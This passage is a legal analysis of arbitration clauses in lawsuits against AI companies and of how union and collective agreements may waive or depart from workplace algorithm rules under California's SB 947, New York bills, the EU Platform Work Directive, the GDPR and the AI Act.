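Changes to existing terms raise the same problem. In August 2026 a federal appeals court refused to enforce a rent-payment site's arbitration clause because the company could rewrite it at will without telling users, a case Goldman's blog also covers. xAI now relies on updated terms in a proposed class action over sexualized images that Grok made of real people. KQED's *Elon Musk's AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* (2026) describes the company's argument that three of the four plaintiffs clicked "Got it" on an update notice and kept using X, the social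 network that includes Grok. The plaintiffs' lawyers reply that one plaintiff joined in 2009, under terms that didn't bind users to later versions.

The fourth plaintiff is not alleged to be an X user. She alleges that her father used Grok to make sexual images of her as a minor, and it is hard to see what terms she could have agreed to. Ashley St. Clair, however, who is suing over similar images, faces a countersuit from xAI under the platform's terms. She told Fortune (2026) that the terms do not apply because her claim concerns images that others had Grok make without her consent, not her own use of the platform.

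Minors can usually get out of contracts they make, but that has not reliably kept their claims in court. When families in Texas sued Character.AI over its chatbots' alleged effects on their children, Google, also a defendant, moved to compel arbitration. MLex's *Character.AI arbitration clause not enforceable against children, parents argue* (2025) reports that the parents argued the clause was "buried" in the terms and could not bind children, and complained that they had no practical choice but to let an arbitrator decide whether it was enforceable. One family went to the arbitrator, who, by the family's account, found that the clause did not cover their claims. A magistrate judge then let the case resume, according to Mealey's *Judge Lifts Arbitration Stay In Family's Chatbot Negligence Suit* (2025). That order came almost seven months after the parents' filing, and the dispute was only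 about who would hear the case.

Judges have sent two comparable children's data cases to arbitration, though neither involves a chatbot:

- In May 2026 Judge Wise, who later ruled against xAI, held six children to the clause their parents had accepted in the terms of Roku, the streaming company. *Click, Agree, and Your Kids Are Bound* (2026) notes that the children had signed nothing themselves.
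- Bloomberg Law's *Roblox Succeeds in Bid to Send Kids' Data Suit to Arbitrator* (2026) covers a ruling against parents who accused the gaming platform of harvesting children's data. That judge found the notice conspicuous enough and the terms not substantively unconscionable.

The next test may be a proposed nationwide class action against OpenAI, which a parent filed on October 13, 2026, on behalf of two children in Hawaii, aged 12 and 16. The parent alleges that ChatGPT's terms are void for minors under California law. According to the complaint, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Sued in Federal Class Action Over Children's ChatGPT Data* (2026), children need only give a name, claim to be at least 13 and click "Continue" to sign up. No court has ruled on whether the terms are void. If the parent's argument succeeds, the arbitration clause could be void along with the rest of the terms,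 although OpenAI might argue that an arbitrator should decide that question too.

Two kinds of claim avoid the arbitration clauses that users accept. A 2022 federal law lets people who allege sexual assault or harassment reject an arbitration clause they signed earlier. *Roblox Can't Get Teen Grooming Suit Arbitrated* (Field, 2025) reports that a California judge applied the law to a boy who says a predator targeted him on the platform, and refused to confine it to workplaces. Users' terms also do not bind public officials, so no clause that a user accepted can send the officials' lawsuits to arbitration. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued the company in the week of the Hawaii suit.

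### Unfair terms in Europe

Under the EU's Unfair Contract Terms Directive of 1993, a term that the consumer did not individually negotiate does not bind the consumer if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance between the parties. The directive's annex of terms that may be unfair includes those that force consumers into arbitration outside the ordinary legal rules. American judges in the Grok cases asked whether the user had seen the clause, but a European judge would also ask whether it was fair, so a clearer sign-up page would not make an unfair clause binding.

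The leading European case, *Mostaza Claro* (2006), began with a mobile phone contract, as *Concepcion* did. A Spanish customer took part in an arbitration without objecting to the arbitration clause and challenged it only after losing. The Court of Justice held that the national court still had to consider whether the clause was unfair, and annul the award if it was. Consumers can also generally sue a company in their home courts, and a clause signed before the dispute cannot take away that right. These rules would help a ChatGPT subscriber in Madrid but not the parcel driver, because the directive does not cover employment contracts. A European driver depends on labor law instead.

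### New York's two bills

New York's legislature tried in 2026 to close some of these gaps for workers. The New York State Senate's *Anti-waiver of employment rights act* (2025), bill S4424-A, would void any contract term that waives or limits an employee's substantive or procedural rights, remedies or claims under the state's Labor Law or Human Rights Law. According to the bill's findings, these rights were always mandatory and some courts misread the statutes. The findings specifically mention clauses that shorten the time for bringing a claim and clauses that waive class actions. The Human Rights Law covers employment discrimination, so the bill would protect a worker who alleges that hiring software discriminated. It would also protect a future right to human review if the legislature placed that right in either law.

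The bill still lets an employee waive claims when settling a genuine dispute that the employer did not start, or in an agreement signed on or after leaving the job. It does not apply to dispute procedures in collective agreements, to union waivers that the statute creating the right expressly authorizes, or where federal law preempts it.

That last exception removes much of the bill's effect on class actions. In *New York Legislature Passes Sweeping "Anti‑Waiver of Employment Rights Act"* (2026), Seyfarth expects class-action waivers inside arbitration agreements to remain enforceable under the Federal Arbitration Act. The bill could even encourage employers to use arbitration. Shea, Tomezsko and Desruisseaux point out in *New York State Legislature Passes Anti-Waiver of Employment Rights Act* (2026) that employers who had preferred a simple jury waiver would probably lose it, while those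 with an arbitration clause would probably keep theirs.

Interstate transport workers are the main exception, because they fall outside the Federal Arbitration Act. National Law Review's *Will New York Ban Class Action Waivers?* (2026) concludes that the bill could void their class-action waivers. After *Flowers Foods v. Brock*, that group may well include New York parcel drivers who drive only local routes.

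The exception for departing workers leaves another gap. If the software dismisses a driver in the evening and the company offers $1,000 the next morning for a release of all claims, the anti-waiver bill would allow the release. A second bill, the No Severance Ultimatums Act, would void it unless the company told the driver about the right to consult a lawyer and allowed 21 days to consider the offer and seven days to revoke after signing. The driver could sign sooner, but according to Mintz's *New York Legislature Passes No Severance Ultimatums Act* (2026), the employer could not obtain an early signature by fraud, by threatening to withdraw the offer, or by paying more for it. Together the bills would ban most waivers before a dispute and slow them down afterward. For federal wage claims, *O'Neil* still gives stronger protection.

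Both bills passed the legislature in the first half of 2026, but neither had a confirmed signature by early December. The severance bill was still pending on November 2, according to WilmerHale's *New York Employment Law Developments to Watch* (2026), and Reed Smith's *What's new in New York employment law* (2026) had earlier listed both as awaiting Governor Kathy Hochul's decision. Hochul signed 40 bills and vetoed 21 in a batch she finished on November 23. Clark's *Full list* (2026) reports that she signed at least five of them after negotiating changes for lawmakers to pass the following year. She could do the same with the anti-waiver bill, so the final exceptions may differ from those the legislature passed. Employers have reason to ask for changes because the bill would take effect immediately and, under the interpretation of its findings in Thompson Coburn's *NY State Legislature Passes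 Anti-Waiver of Employment Rights Act* (2026), would cover contracts that workers have already signed.

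## Can a union contract waive an AI law for the workers it covers?

A union contract can waive an AI law if the statute allows it, as California's SB 947 does. The law, which supporters call the No Robo Bosses Act, exempts workers whose union contract waives it and meets further conditions. One is that the contract provide "protection from algorithmic management". SB 947 doesn't define algorithmic management, which usually means using automated systems to assign, monitor, evaluate, pay or discipline workers. A parcel driver who could not individually waive human review could therefore lose it through a union contract, and it is unclear what the driver must get in return.

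### From SB 7 to SB 947

SB 947 was the legislature's second attempt, after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 7 on October 13, 2025. As enrolled, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 7* (2025) would have required employers to give affected workers 30 days' notice before first using an automated decision system, and barred them from using customer ratings as a system's main input. In his veto message, quoted in an Assembly privacy committee analysis, Newsom objected to "unfocused notification requirements" that covered even harmless tools. He also thought customer ratings were a useful way to reward good workers.

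SB 947 dropped the advance notice and was then narrowed further. The March 2026 draft required an independent human investigation whenever software merely assisted a decision to discipline or dismiss. It also covered independent contractors and let workers or their union sue. By early June, the investigation was required only where the employer relied primarily on the software. The draft that the Assembly labor committee considered on June 10 still included the right to sue, but that right was gone two weeks later. Later amendments limited the bill to employees and, as CalMatters' record of the bill shows, allowed the Labor Commissioner to enforce it instead of requiring the commissioner to do so.

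Most of what survived concerns discipline and dismissal. Besides the human check, an employer that relies primarily on the software must give the worker a separate, plain-language written notice when it announces the decision. The notice must disclose that the employer relied primarily on the software and that a human corroborated the output, and include contact details for a person who can explain more. On request, the worker gets a description of their own data that the software used. The law also bans some uses outright, such as inferring a worker's religion or disability.

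### What the union contract must contain

The exemption is a single sentence in the enacted text, which GovBuddy reproduces, and it is identical to the one in SB 7. It applies if the contract "explicitly waives this part in clear and unambiguous terms", so the contract has to identify the law it is waiving. Many union contracts have a management-rights clause, which leaves decisions such as how to organize work and which equipment to use to the company. Such a clause would not be enough, and neither would a union's silence while the company installed scoring software.

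"This part" means the whole law. A union apparently can't use the exemption to replace only the notice with something better, because the exemption requires waiving everything, including the ban on inferring protected characteristics and the law's own protection against retaliation. Other statutes against discrimination and retaliation would still apply, but it is hard to see why a union would want to give up these protections.

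The contract must also expressly cover "the wages or earning, working conditions, and other terms and conditions of work". Nearly every full union contract does, so this condition mainly stops a company and a union from signing an agreement that only waives the law.

That leaves "protection from algorithmic management" as the only condition that requires anything in return, and SB 947 leaves three things open.

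**How much protection is enough?** Suppose the parcel drivers' union waives SB 947, and the contract provides that "the company will use automated systems fairly and will inform the union of major changes". This clause arguably gives drivers some protection from algorithmic management. A clause requiring two human reviewers, access to the underlying data and back pay for mistakes would protect them far more, but SB 947 does not distinguish between the two clauses.

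The exemption's wording does not require a contract to protect drivers about as well as SB 947 does. Algorithmic management also includes routing, pace and pay, which SB 947 hardly touches, so an employer could argue that limits on how the software sets delivery quotas are enough, even if the contract lets the software fire people. The mismatch probably comes from the bill's history. SB 7 regulated systems that affected pay, schedules and assignments as well as dismissals, and the legislature narrowed the duties without revisiting the exemption.

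Nobody has to approve the contract in advance, so the waiver would probably first be questioned when a dismissed driver complained to the Labor Commissioner and the company relied on it. California courts generally read exemptions from wage laws narrowly and make employers prove that they qualify. If they treat SB 947 the same way, the company would have to show that its contract is protective enough. But the exemption depends on what the contract provides, so a company that broke its promise might keep the exemption, leaving the driver with a grievance under the contract but no claim under the statute.

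The sentence also does not address what happens when a contract expires. The summary at the top of the act refers to a "valid" collective bargaining agreement, but that word is missing from the exemption. American employers must usually keep most contract terms in place while they negotiate a new contract, so a company could argue that the waiver continues too. If talks deadlock, the company can often impose its final offer. A waiver imposed this way should fail because no union agreed to it, but SB 947 does not spell this out, whereas California's 2021 law on rehiring hotel and other hospitality workers after the pandemic did.

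### Older California waiver clauses

California has let unions contract out of employment laws for decades. The price varies a lot:

| Law | What the union can give up | What the contract must contain |
|---|---|---|
| Grocery worker retention (2015) | Workers' right to keep their jobs for 90 days after a store changes owners | A term stating that the agreement supersedes the law |
| Hospitality recall (2021) | Laid-off workers' right to be offered work first | An explicit waiver |
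| Overtime | The state's overtime rules | Wages, hours and conditions; premium pay for all overtime; hourly pay at least 30 percent above the state minimum wage |
| Paid sick leave (2014) | The state's sick leave rules | The overtime conditions, plus paid leave and binding arbitration of disputes over it |
| Construction exemption from the Private Attorneys General Act (2018) | Workers' right to sue for penalties on the state's behalf | The overtime conditions, an explicit waiver, a ban on the violations that workers could have sued over, and binding arbitration with nearly all the usual remedies |
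| SB 947 (2026) | All of the law's rules on automated decisions | An explicit waiver; wages and conditions; "protection from algorithmic management" |

The grocery law requires the least in exchange for a waiver. A union can give up the 90 days and get nothing in return, although the right applies only when a store is sold and ends soon afterward.

The construction exemption sets the highest bar for a waiver. It applies to the Private Attorneys General Act, the California law that lets employees sue for penalties on the state's behalf. A construction union can waive that law, but workers keep all their underlying rights to wages, breaks and safety, and an arbitrator enforces them instead of a court. A union that waives SB 947 gives up the underlying rights as well.

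The 30 percent test is also easy to check. California's minimum wage in 2026 was $16.90 an hour, so a contract had to pay at least $21.97, which anyone can confirm from a payslip. There is no similar figure for protection from software, but the sick leave law requires the contract to provide the same kind of benefit as the law would have, and it names the body that settles disputes. Similarly, SB 947 could have required any contract that waives it to provide for human review before dismissal and for binding arbitration.

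Other legal systems have tests for comparing an agreement with the law it displaces, and SB 947 adopts none of them. It requires more than the grocery law does, but how much more depends on how the Labor Commissioner or a court interprets four words in its text.

### The laws signed the same day

Newsom signed three other workplace AI laws on September 30, 2026, and none of them has a union exemption. *AB 1883* (GovBuddy, 2026) bans AI surveillance tools that infer workers' emotions or collect data from their nervous systems. *AB 1331* (GovBuddy, 2026) generally prohibits surveillance in workplace bathrooms. *SB 951* (GovBuddy, 2026) requires employers that must already give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff to disclose whether AI or other automation substantially caused it and which job functions will be automated.

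A union almost certainly cannot waive any of these laws. The Civil Code provision that would defeat an individual driver's waiver of SB 947 also applies to unions, and the legislature wrote an exemption the same week, so it could have included one here if it had wanted to.

SB 951 once deferred to union contracts. A June 2026 draft gave displaced workers the first chance to bid for other jobs with the employer, except where that conflicted with a collective agreement. It also preserved any greater protection in such an agreement, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 951* (2026). The legislature dropped the bidding right, so the exception for conflicting contracts was no longer needed. Unions can still negotiate more notice than the law requires.

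It makes some sense that SB 947 is the exception. Unions already bargain over discipline and dismissal, and most of their contracts have a procedure for challenging both. A layoff notice also goes to state and local governments, which use it to plan help for people losing their jobs, and a union should not be able to waive it on the governments' behalf.

These laws are among the protections that remain for a driver whose union waives SB 947. The company still couldn't use AI to read the driver's emotions. The state's privacy regulations, which provide an opt-out or a human appeal, would also still apply to a large private employer, because the union can waive only "this part" of the Labor Code. But those regulations cover only decisions that software makes in place of a person. They don't cover a decision by a manager who weighs the score seriously but gives it too much credit. SB 947 does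 cover that decision if the company relies primarily on the score.

### Federal limits on what a union can waive

A state that exempts union workers from a protection risks conflict with federal labor law, which guarantees the right to bargain collectively. In *Livadas v. Bradshaw* (1994), California's Labor Commissioner had refused to help a grocery clerk collect a penalty for late final pay because her union contract had an arbitration clause. The Supreme Court held that the state could not deny her the protection simply because she had a union contract. It added that its ruling did not threaten narrow laws that let a union opt out of a state standard, and SB 947 appears to be one of those.

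Stricter rules apply to rights under federal statutes. In *Wright v. Universal Maritime Service Corp.* (1998), Ceasar Wright, a longshoreman, had settled a claim for permanent disability and later returned to work. Employers turned him away because of the earlier claim, and he sued for disability discrimination. They argued that the arbitration clause in his union contract barred him from suing. The clause covered disputes in general terms and did not mention discrimination law. The justices unanimously held that a union's waiver of members' right to take a federal statutory claim to court must be "clear and unmistakable", and that this clause did not meet that standard. They did not decide whether a clear waiver would be enforceable.

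In *14 Penn Plaza v. Pyett* (2009), the Supreme Court voted 5 to 4 to enforce a union contract that required workers to arbitrate federal age discrimination claims. The owner of a Manhattan office building had brought in a security contractor, with the union's consent, and moved its night watchmen to less desirable jobs as porters and cleaners. The watchmen claimed age discrimination, but their contract specifically listed the federal age discrimination law among the claims that had to go to arbitration. The majority reasoned that the contract changed only where the claims would be heard and left the right itself intact. It repeated that a union cannot waive its members' substantive protection against discrimination.

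A worker covered by a union contract often does not control how their claim is arbitrated, unlike an individual who signs an arbitration clause. The union dropped the watchmen's age claims from the arbitration because it had agreed to the security contractor that displaced them. The Court declined to decide what happens when a union blocks such a claim, and some lower courts have since let these workers sue. A union that refuses to pursue a grievance breaks its duty to members only if it acts arbitrarily, discriminatorily or in bad faith, which is hard to prove.

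For the parcel drivers, *Pyett* matters mainly when scoring software discriminates. If the software systematically marked down older drivers, they would have a claim under the same federal law as the watchmen. A contract that named that law could require them to arbitrate the claim, and the same union that had negotiated over the software might decide whether the claim went to arbitration.

### Losing a state claim without a waiver

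Union workers can also lose a state-law claim that nobody waived. Section 301 of the Labor Management Relations Act of 1947 lets employers and unions sue in federal court over breaches of their contracts. The Supreme Court has held that these contracts must have the same meaning in every state, so federal law governs their interpretation, and the arbitrator the parties chose usually interprets them. Section 301 therefore preempts a state-law claim that depends on what a union contract means. Under *Lingle v. Norge* (1988), a claim survives if a court can decide it without interpreting the contract, even if an arbitrator would look at the same facts.

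Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act shows how far a union contract can go in waiving a law's protections. A company must get written consent before it collects a fingerprint or hand scan, and people can sue for at least $1,000 per violation without showing harm. Many employers used such scans to record working hours. The act has no exemption for union contracts, but it lets a person's "legally authorized representative" give consent.

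In *Miller v. Southwest Airlines* (2019), a federal appeals court held that a union is a worker's "legally authorized representative" under Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act. The airlines argued that the unions had consented, perhaps through a management-rights clause, and the court reasoned that deciding this required interpreting the union contract. The case fell under the Railway Labor Act, which covers airlines and sends contract disputes to special boards, though lawyers often group it with cases under section 301 of the Labor Management Relations Act. The same court extended its reasoning to section 301 in *Fernandez v. Kerry* (2021).

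The Illinois Supreme Court followed in *Walton v. Roosevelt University* (2023). William Walton, a former campus safety employee, alleged that the university had scanned his hand for timekeeping without proper consent. The university relied on a broad management-rights clause. The court held that section 301 preempted the claim, largely because federal courts had agreed on the point.

Walton's claim was kept out of court even though no court had found that the union agreed to hand scans. The union might have agreed, and only the contract's own dispute procedure could settle whether it had. Contract grievances often must be filed within days or weeks, so a former employee who sues years later may have no way left to pursue the claim. A non-union worker using the same scanner could have gone to court. Under *Wright*, a vague clause cannot keep a federal discrimination claim out of court, but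 in Illinois a vague clause kept out a state privacy claim.

SB 947 is less exposed because it has no provision for a representative to consent on a worker's behalf, and a union can waive it only explicitly. If the drivers' contract contains no waiver, the Labor Commissioner doesn't need to interpret the contract to ask whether a human corroborated the dismissal.

The risk comes when the contract does contain a waiver, because deciding whether it provides "protection from algorithmic management" requires reading the contract. A federal appeals court dealt with a similar issue in *Curtis v. Irwin Industries* (2019), where an oil platform worker claimed overtime under California law. His union contract met the conditions of the state's overtime exemption, so the court treated his right to overtime as coming from the contract alone and held that section 301 preempted the claim. An employer could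 cite *Curtis* to argue that an arbitrator should also handle any dispute over an SB 947 waiver. If that argument succeeded, an arbitrator chosen by the company and the union would decide whether the contract they wrote gave workers enough protection.

The Labor Commissioner's best answer to a section 301 challenge would be that SB 947's condition is a question of state law, and that checking whether a contract meets it is different from interpreting the contract. That argument is easier to defend if the condition is simple, such as a pay rate, than if it requires judging whether a clause on scoring software is good enough. No court has ruled on this, since the law does not become operative until July 2027. SB 947 also covers public employers, but section 301 does not, so the challenge would not arise for city or county workers.

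### Why unions wanted the exemption

The California Federation of Labor Unions (2026), which sponsored SB 947, celebrated its signing as a victory. A union federation has good reasons to sponsor a protection that unions can then give up.

A union contract can protect workers better than SB 947 does. The Teamsters' national contract with UPS has for years barred the company from firing drivers solely on GPS tracking data, except for dishonesty. For other offenses, the company needs direct observation or other corroborating evidence. So UPS drivers had a rule much like SB 947's long before the legislature wrote one. Their rule is narrower in some ways, since SB 947 makes no exception for dishonesty and applies to lesser discipline, but a contract typically has a stronger remedy. Full back pay for a driver who earns $1,000 a week and wins reinstatement after six months in arbitration would be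 about $26,000, whereas the civil penalty under SB 947 is $500 per violation. The law lets the Commissioner or a prosecutor seek an injunction and punitive damages, but the driver can't bring that case. The Private Attorneys General Act may at most let the driver sue for the penalty.

A contract can also cover matters that the legislature dropped, such as advance notice and algorithmic pay, and the parties can renegotiate it every few years as the software changes. A union that can waive a right can also trade it for other terms. Only about one in seven California workers belongs to a union, so most workers will rely on the statute however unions use the exemption.

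Uber and Lyft made a related argument against the bill, according to the Senate labor committee's analysis. A 2025 California law lets rideshare drivers unionize and requires negotiation over how the companies deactivate drivers' accounts. The companies argued that SB 947 would replace that negotiation with "top-down rules". The final law does not cover their drivers because they are independent contractors. But the argument shows that companies, too, may prefer bargaining to a statute, particularly if they expect to get better terms that way.

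### The case against it

The main objection is that the exemption protects workers only as well as their union does. A strong union will ask for human review and more, but a weak one might accept a sentence about fairness in return for a small raise. Either contract would bind drivers who voted against it. The drivers most likely to lose their jobs to a bad score may be new or few in number, and a union that answers to the majority could reasonably decide that higher pay for everyone matters more than protecting them. A union can legitimately make that kind of choice about wages, but it is less clear that it can do so about whether a human checks the evidence before someone loses a job.

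A union may also have to make concessions to keep a right that it can waive, since employers can ask for a waiver in every round of negotiations. A mandatory rule would remove that pressure. Because only a unionized company can get a waiver, critics can argue that the exemption rewards companies for accepting a union, perhaps a compliant one. Business groups have made that argument against city minimum wage laws with similar clauses. Federal law bans company-dominated unions, but an independent union can still be ineffective.

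Cities and counties objected to the condition on algorithmic management, telling the Senate committee that it could draw essential hospital systems into bargaining, because a public hospital that wanted a waiver would have to negotiate over the software it runs on. They also pointed out that their union contracts already let employees appeal personnel decisions. That is a fair argument for letting a good contract replace the statute, but most ordinary grievance procedures start after a dismissal, while SB 947 requires the human check before it.

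## How far may European collective agreements depart from rules on algorithms at work?

European collective agreements may set lower standards than the EU's rules on algorithms at work on only a few points, and only where national law permits it. By contrast, California's SB 947 lets a union waive the whole law. The EU's Platform Work Directive gives unions and companies more freedom over some rules than others, and EU data protection law gives them almost no freedom to lower its standards.

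The directive covers digital labor platforms, which are companies that use automated systems to organize people's paid work for customers who order online. Food delivery and ride-hailing apps are the best-known examples. The parcel company would count if customers booked deliveries through its app and the app assigned the drivers, but a factory that scored its staff with the same software would not.

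### What platforms must do

The directive bans platforms from processing data about a worker's emotional state or private conversations, collecting data while the worker is off duty, or using data to predict whether someone will join a union or strike. These bans apply even if the worker consents. Under the preamble, platforms should not rely on consent for any processing of workers' data. Wray (2026), in *The Platform Work Directive*, a guide for the European Trade Union Confederation, points out that no article repeats this, so a court could treat it as a statement of principle.

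The platform must also tell each worker in writing, by the first working day, what its systems monitor, which main parameters they use, how much weight each carries, and what can lead to account closure. Workers' representatives get more detailed information before the platform introduces or changes a system.

At least every two years, the platform must evaluate, with workers' representatives, how automated decisions affect workers. The people who oversee the software must have the authority to override it, and the platform may not punish them for doing so. The directive requires a human to make any decision to suspend a worker or end the contract, and the worker must get written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or offer compensation.

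Wrongful suspensions seem to be common. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) cites a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas. Nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of that group were later cleared of wrongdoing.

Platforms must also assess how their systems affect workers' safety and mental health, and may not use them in a way that puts "undue pressure" on workers. Before introducing a system or changing it substantially, platforms must consult workers' representatives, who may bring in an expert. If the platform has more than 250 workers in the country, it pays the expert's reasonable costs. The data rules also protect self-employed people, with some exceptions, but those on safety and consultation cover only workers with an employment relationship.

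### What an agreement may change

Article 28 sets out where a collective agreement may depart from the directive, and Article 26 lets agreements improve on any of it. Together they produce this result:

| Rules | What a collective agreement may do |
|---|---|
| Presumption of employment (Articles 4 and 5) | Add protection |
| Banned uses of data and impact assessments (Articles 7 and 8) | Add protection |
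| Transparency, human oversight and human review (Articles 9 to 11) | Add protection, or set more specific rules that protect workers' data |
| Safety and consultation (Articles 12 and 13) | Set different arrangements, if the member state allows it and the agreement respects workers' "overall protection" |
| Information about the workforce for authorities and unions (Article 17) | The same, but only if the state has also entrusted unions and employers with implementing the directive |

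A more specific rule adds detail to a protection without reducing it. For example, the directive does not define the "main parameters" that a platform must disclose. According to Wray, the Spanish union confederation CCOO takes them to include the variables an algorithm uses, the weight of each one, and the rules and instructions that guide them. An agreement could adopt that definition. But a definition that left out customer ratings, when ratings lower a driver's score, should fail even though it is just as specific, because Article 28 allows only rules that "ensure the protection" of workers' rights over their data.

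For safety and consultation, an agreement may contain different arrangements, not just more detailed ones. These must respect the "overall protection" of workers, which the directive does not define. If the parcel drivers' union gives up the paid expert in return for a permanent committee with its own data analyst, the agreement probably meets that requirement, because the new right is similar and perhaps better. If the union instead gives up the expert for an extra €20 a month in pay, the result depends on what overall protection means. The raise might make up for the loss if the phrase refers to the whole package of working conditions, but it is irrelevant if the phrase refers to protection from unsafe or unexplained software. The Court of Justice has required compensating benefits under the same phrase in the EU's directive on agency work, but it has not ruled on the phrase here.

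Other rules limit how much a bad agreement could harm the drivers. Article 28 permits departures only from this directive, so the EU's general safety directive of 1989 still obliges the company to assess and prevent risks. The drivers' representatives would also keep their right to a detailed description of a new system before the platform uses it, because that right comes from the article on transparency, which an agreement cannot change. But an agreement could remove the platform's duty to discuss the system with them and to pay for an expert, and a union that cannot afford its own expert would get much less use from the description.

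The EU's general 2002 directive on consulting employees already lets member states allow unions and employers to negotiate their own procedures. Article 28 extends that approach to decisions about software.

The article on human review leaves intact any dismissal procedures in collective agreements. This most naturally means that a driver can use both the union's grievance procedure and the directive's review, but a platform could argue that the grievance procedure replaces the review. The platform could not use this clause to let software decide on the dismissal, because a different article requires a human to make that decision.

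### How the derogation entered the directive

The European Commission proposed the directive in December 2021. In late 2022 the Czech government, then chairing the negotiations between member states, added a draft article that would have let national collective agreements depart from some of its provisions. Brave New Europe's *Czech Republic tried to include collective agreements as substitute for legal provisions* quotes the Euractiv journalist Théo Bourgery-Gonse, who reported that the Commission feared legal uncertainty and agreements that deviated from the GDPR. The Czechs then toned down the wording considerably.

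Campaigners for riders and drivers had different objections. Felipe Corredor Álvarez of the Spanish group RidersXDerechos argued that the law should take precedence over any deal between a dominant company and precarious workers. Ben Ali Brahim, who led a French union of Uber drivers, asked who would pay dues to a union that signed terms worse than the directive's. The Belgian activist Anne Dufresne warned about "yellow" unions that accept partnership on the platforms' terms.

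Recent agreements gave reason to worry. In May 2022 the British union GMB signed an agreement with Deliveroo that treated riders as self-employed. That October a Belgian union signed the first agreement with Uber in the EU, and the two sides "agreed to disagree" about whether drivers were employees.

Two provisional agreements on the Platform Work Directive failed before the compromise of March 2024 (Durri 2025, *"Connecting the dots" between the Platform Work Directive*). The final text addresses the campaigners' most serious fear, because collective agreements cannot depart from the presumption of employment. They also cannot depart from the articles on data, which fits the Commission's concern about the GDPR.

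The objection about weak unions still applies to safety and consultation. Article 28 lets national law and practice determine who may sign. Wray warns of "sham agreements" with unions that platforms have chosen and often fund. Countries with loose rules on which unions can bargain would be most exposed to these.

### The deadline of December 2, 2026

Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia implemented the directive on time, according to Haász's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (2026). About ten other states had finished consulting unions and employers or had published a work plan. Haász doesn't mention any country using the derogation, and most had no new law that could have permitted it. Simet and Bacciarelli counted eight states, including Germany and Denmark, that had not published a draft. Germany's upper house had urged the government to present one before the deadline,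 according to Bronowicka and Kocher's *Employees without Employers* (2026).

For now, the lack of minimum protections in some countries matters more than the power of collective agreements to depart from them. A directive binds member states, so a driver generally cannot sue a private platform under it until national law puts it into effect. In countries that are late in doing so, unions are bargaining without the new protections.

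Governments could also lower the existing minimum. In *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*, Stawiska (2026) reports union warnings that some governments plan to weaken their current labor laws. Article 26 bars governments from using the directive as grounds for reducing the general level of protection for platform workers or the existing powers of their representatives. In Germany, an employer cannot introduce monitoring technology without the agreement of the works council, the elected body that represents its staff, or a ruling from an arbitration panel. Germany could not use the directive to justify replacing that power with a right to be consulted.

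But Article 26 still allows governments to cut protection for reasons unrelated to implementing the directive. In *Angelidaki* (2009), a case about Greek workers on fixed-term contracts, the Court of Justice held that a similar clause prohibits only cuts connected with implementation. Unions may find it hard to prove that connection.

### Collective agreements under the GDPR

The GDPR applies directly in every member state, so its protections do not depend on the late national laws implementing the directive. In August 2026, before the Netherlands had implemented the directive, Dutch regulators fined Uber €825 million for firing drivers through automated systems, as Simet and Bacciarelli note.

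Article 88 of the GDPR allows laws, union contracts and works council agreements to set more specific rules on employees' data. The rules must contain "suitable and specific measures" to safeguard workers' dignity, interests and fundamental rights. Article 28 of the Platform Work Directive uses much of the same wording, so the case law on Article 88 is the best available guide to what a union can agree about drivers' data.

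The Court of Justice explained what "more specific" means in case C-34/21 (2023). During the pandemic, the education ministry in the German state of Hesse livestreamed school lessons. It asked pupils or their parents for consent, but for teachers it relied on a state law that allowed employers to process data necessary for the employment relationship. The teachers' staff committee sued. The Court held that a "more specific" rule must add something particular to employment, not merely repeat the GDPR's general conditions, and must include the required safeguards. Courts must disregard a rule that fails this test, unless it qualifies as a legal basis under another part of the GDPR.

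Unlike that case, *K GmbH* (December 2024) concerned an agreement rather than a statute. A German company was testing Workday, a cloud-based personnel system, and copied employees' data to its parent company's server in the United States. An agreement with the works council allowed it to transfer certain details, such as names, starting dates and work email addresses, but it also sent salary details, home contact details, tax numbers and marital status. The chair of the works council sued for damages as an employee.

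Germany's highest labor court asked whether an agreement only had to contain the safeguards in Article 88. The Court of Justice answered that it must also meet the GDPR's other requirements, such as the rule that processing be necessary and the stricter conditions for sensitive data. The German court also asked whether judges should defer to the parties' view of what was necessary. The Court of Justice accepted that employers and workers' representatives usually know the workplace well, but held that this does not limit judicial review. The parties may not compromise on data protection for reasons of economy or convenience. The employee eventually won €200 for losing control of the data that the agreement did not cover.

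*K GmbH* rules out the kind of trade that SB 947 permits. If the parcel drivers' union let the company track drivers' phones at home in return for a raise, a European judge could strike down the clause even if every driver had voted for it. The drivers would not have to show that the union was weak or corrupt.

A drawback of full review is that a company has less reason to offer concessions in return for a detailed agreement on software, because it cannot be sure that a court will uphold the agreement. A well-reasoned explanation in the agreement of why each kind of data is necessary is still useful evidence in court, though not conclusive.

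*K GmbH* left open whether a collective agreement can count as a national law authorizing fully automated decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR. If it can, a union outside the platform economy might be able to authorize automated dismissals, with safeguards. Platform workers will not face this risk once their country implements the Platform Work Directive.

### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, treats software that helps employers hire, evaluate or dismiss people as high-risk. It will require employers to inform workers before using such software and to put trained people in charge of overseeing it. A regulation like this can prevent member states from adding their own rules on the same subject, because it is meant to create a single set of rules across the EU market. Article 2(11) avoids this for work by allowing the EU and member states to keep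 or introduce laws that are more favorable to workers, and to encourage or allow collective agreements that are more favorable to them.

Unlike Article 28 of the Platform Work Directive, Article 2(11) of the AI Act contains no derogation, so a union can add to the Act's duties but cannot relax them. The comparison of which rules are more favourable to workers also seems narrower. The wording on national laws refers to protecting workers' rights "in respect of the use of AI systems by employers", and higher pay would not improve those rights. The same wording suggests a limit on what states can add. States can restrict how the parcel company uses scoring software, but Article 2(11) does not clearly let them impose extra design requirements on the vendor.

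### What actual agreements have added

Spain has some of the clearest examples. A 2021 agreement for the banking sector gave employees a right not to be subject to decisions based exclusively on automated variables, except where the law allows such decisions. Employees who disagree with such a decision can ask for a person to intervene. Banks must also tell workers' representatives what data an algorithm uses and how it works, but only when it makes personnel decisions without human involvement.

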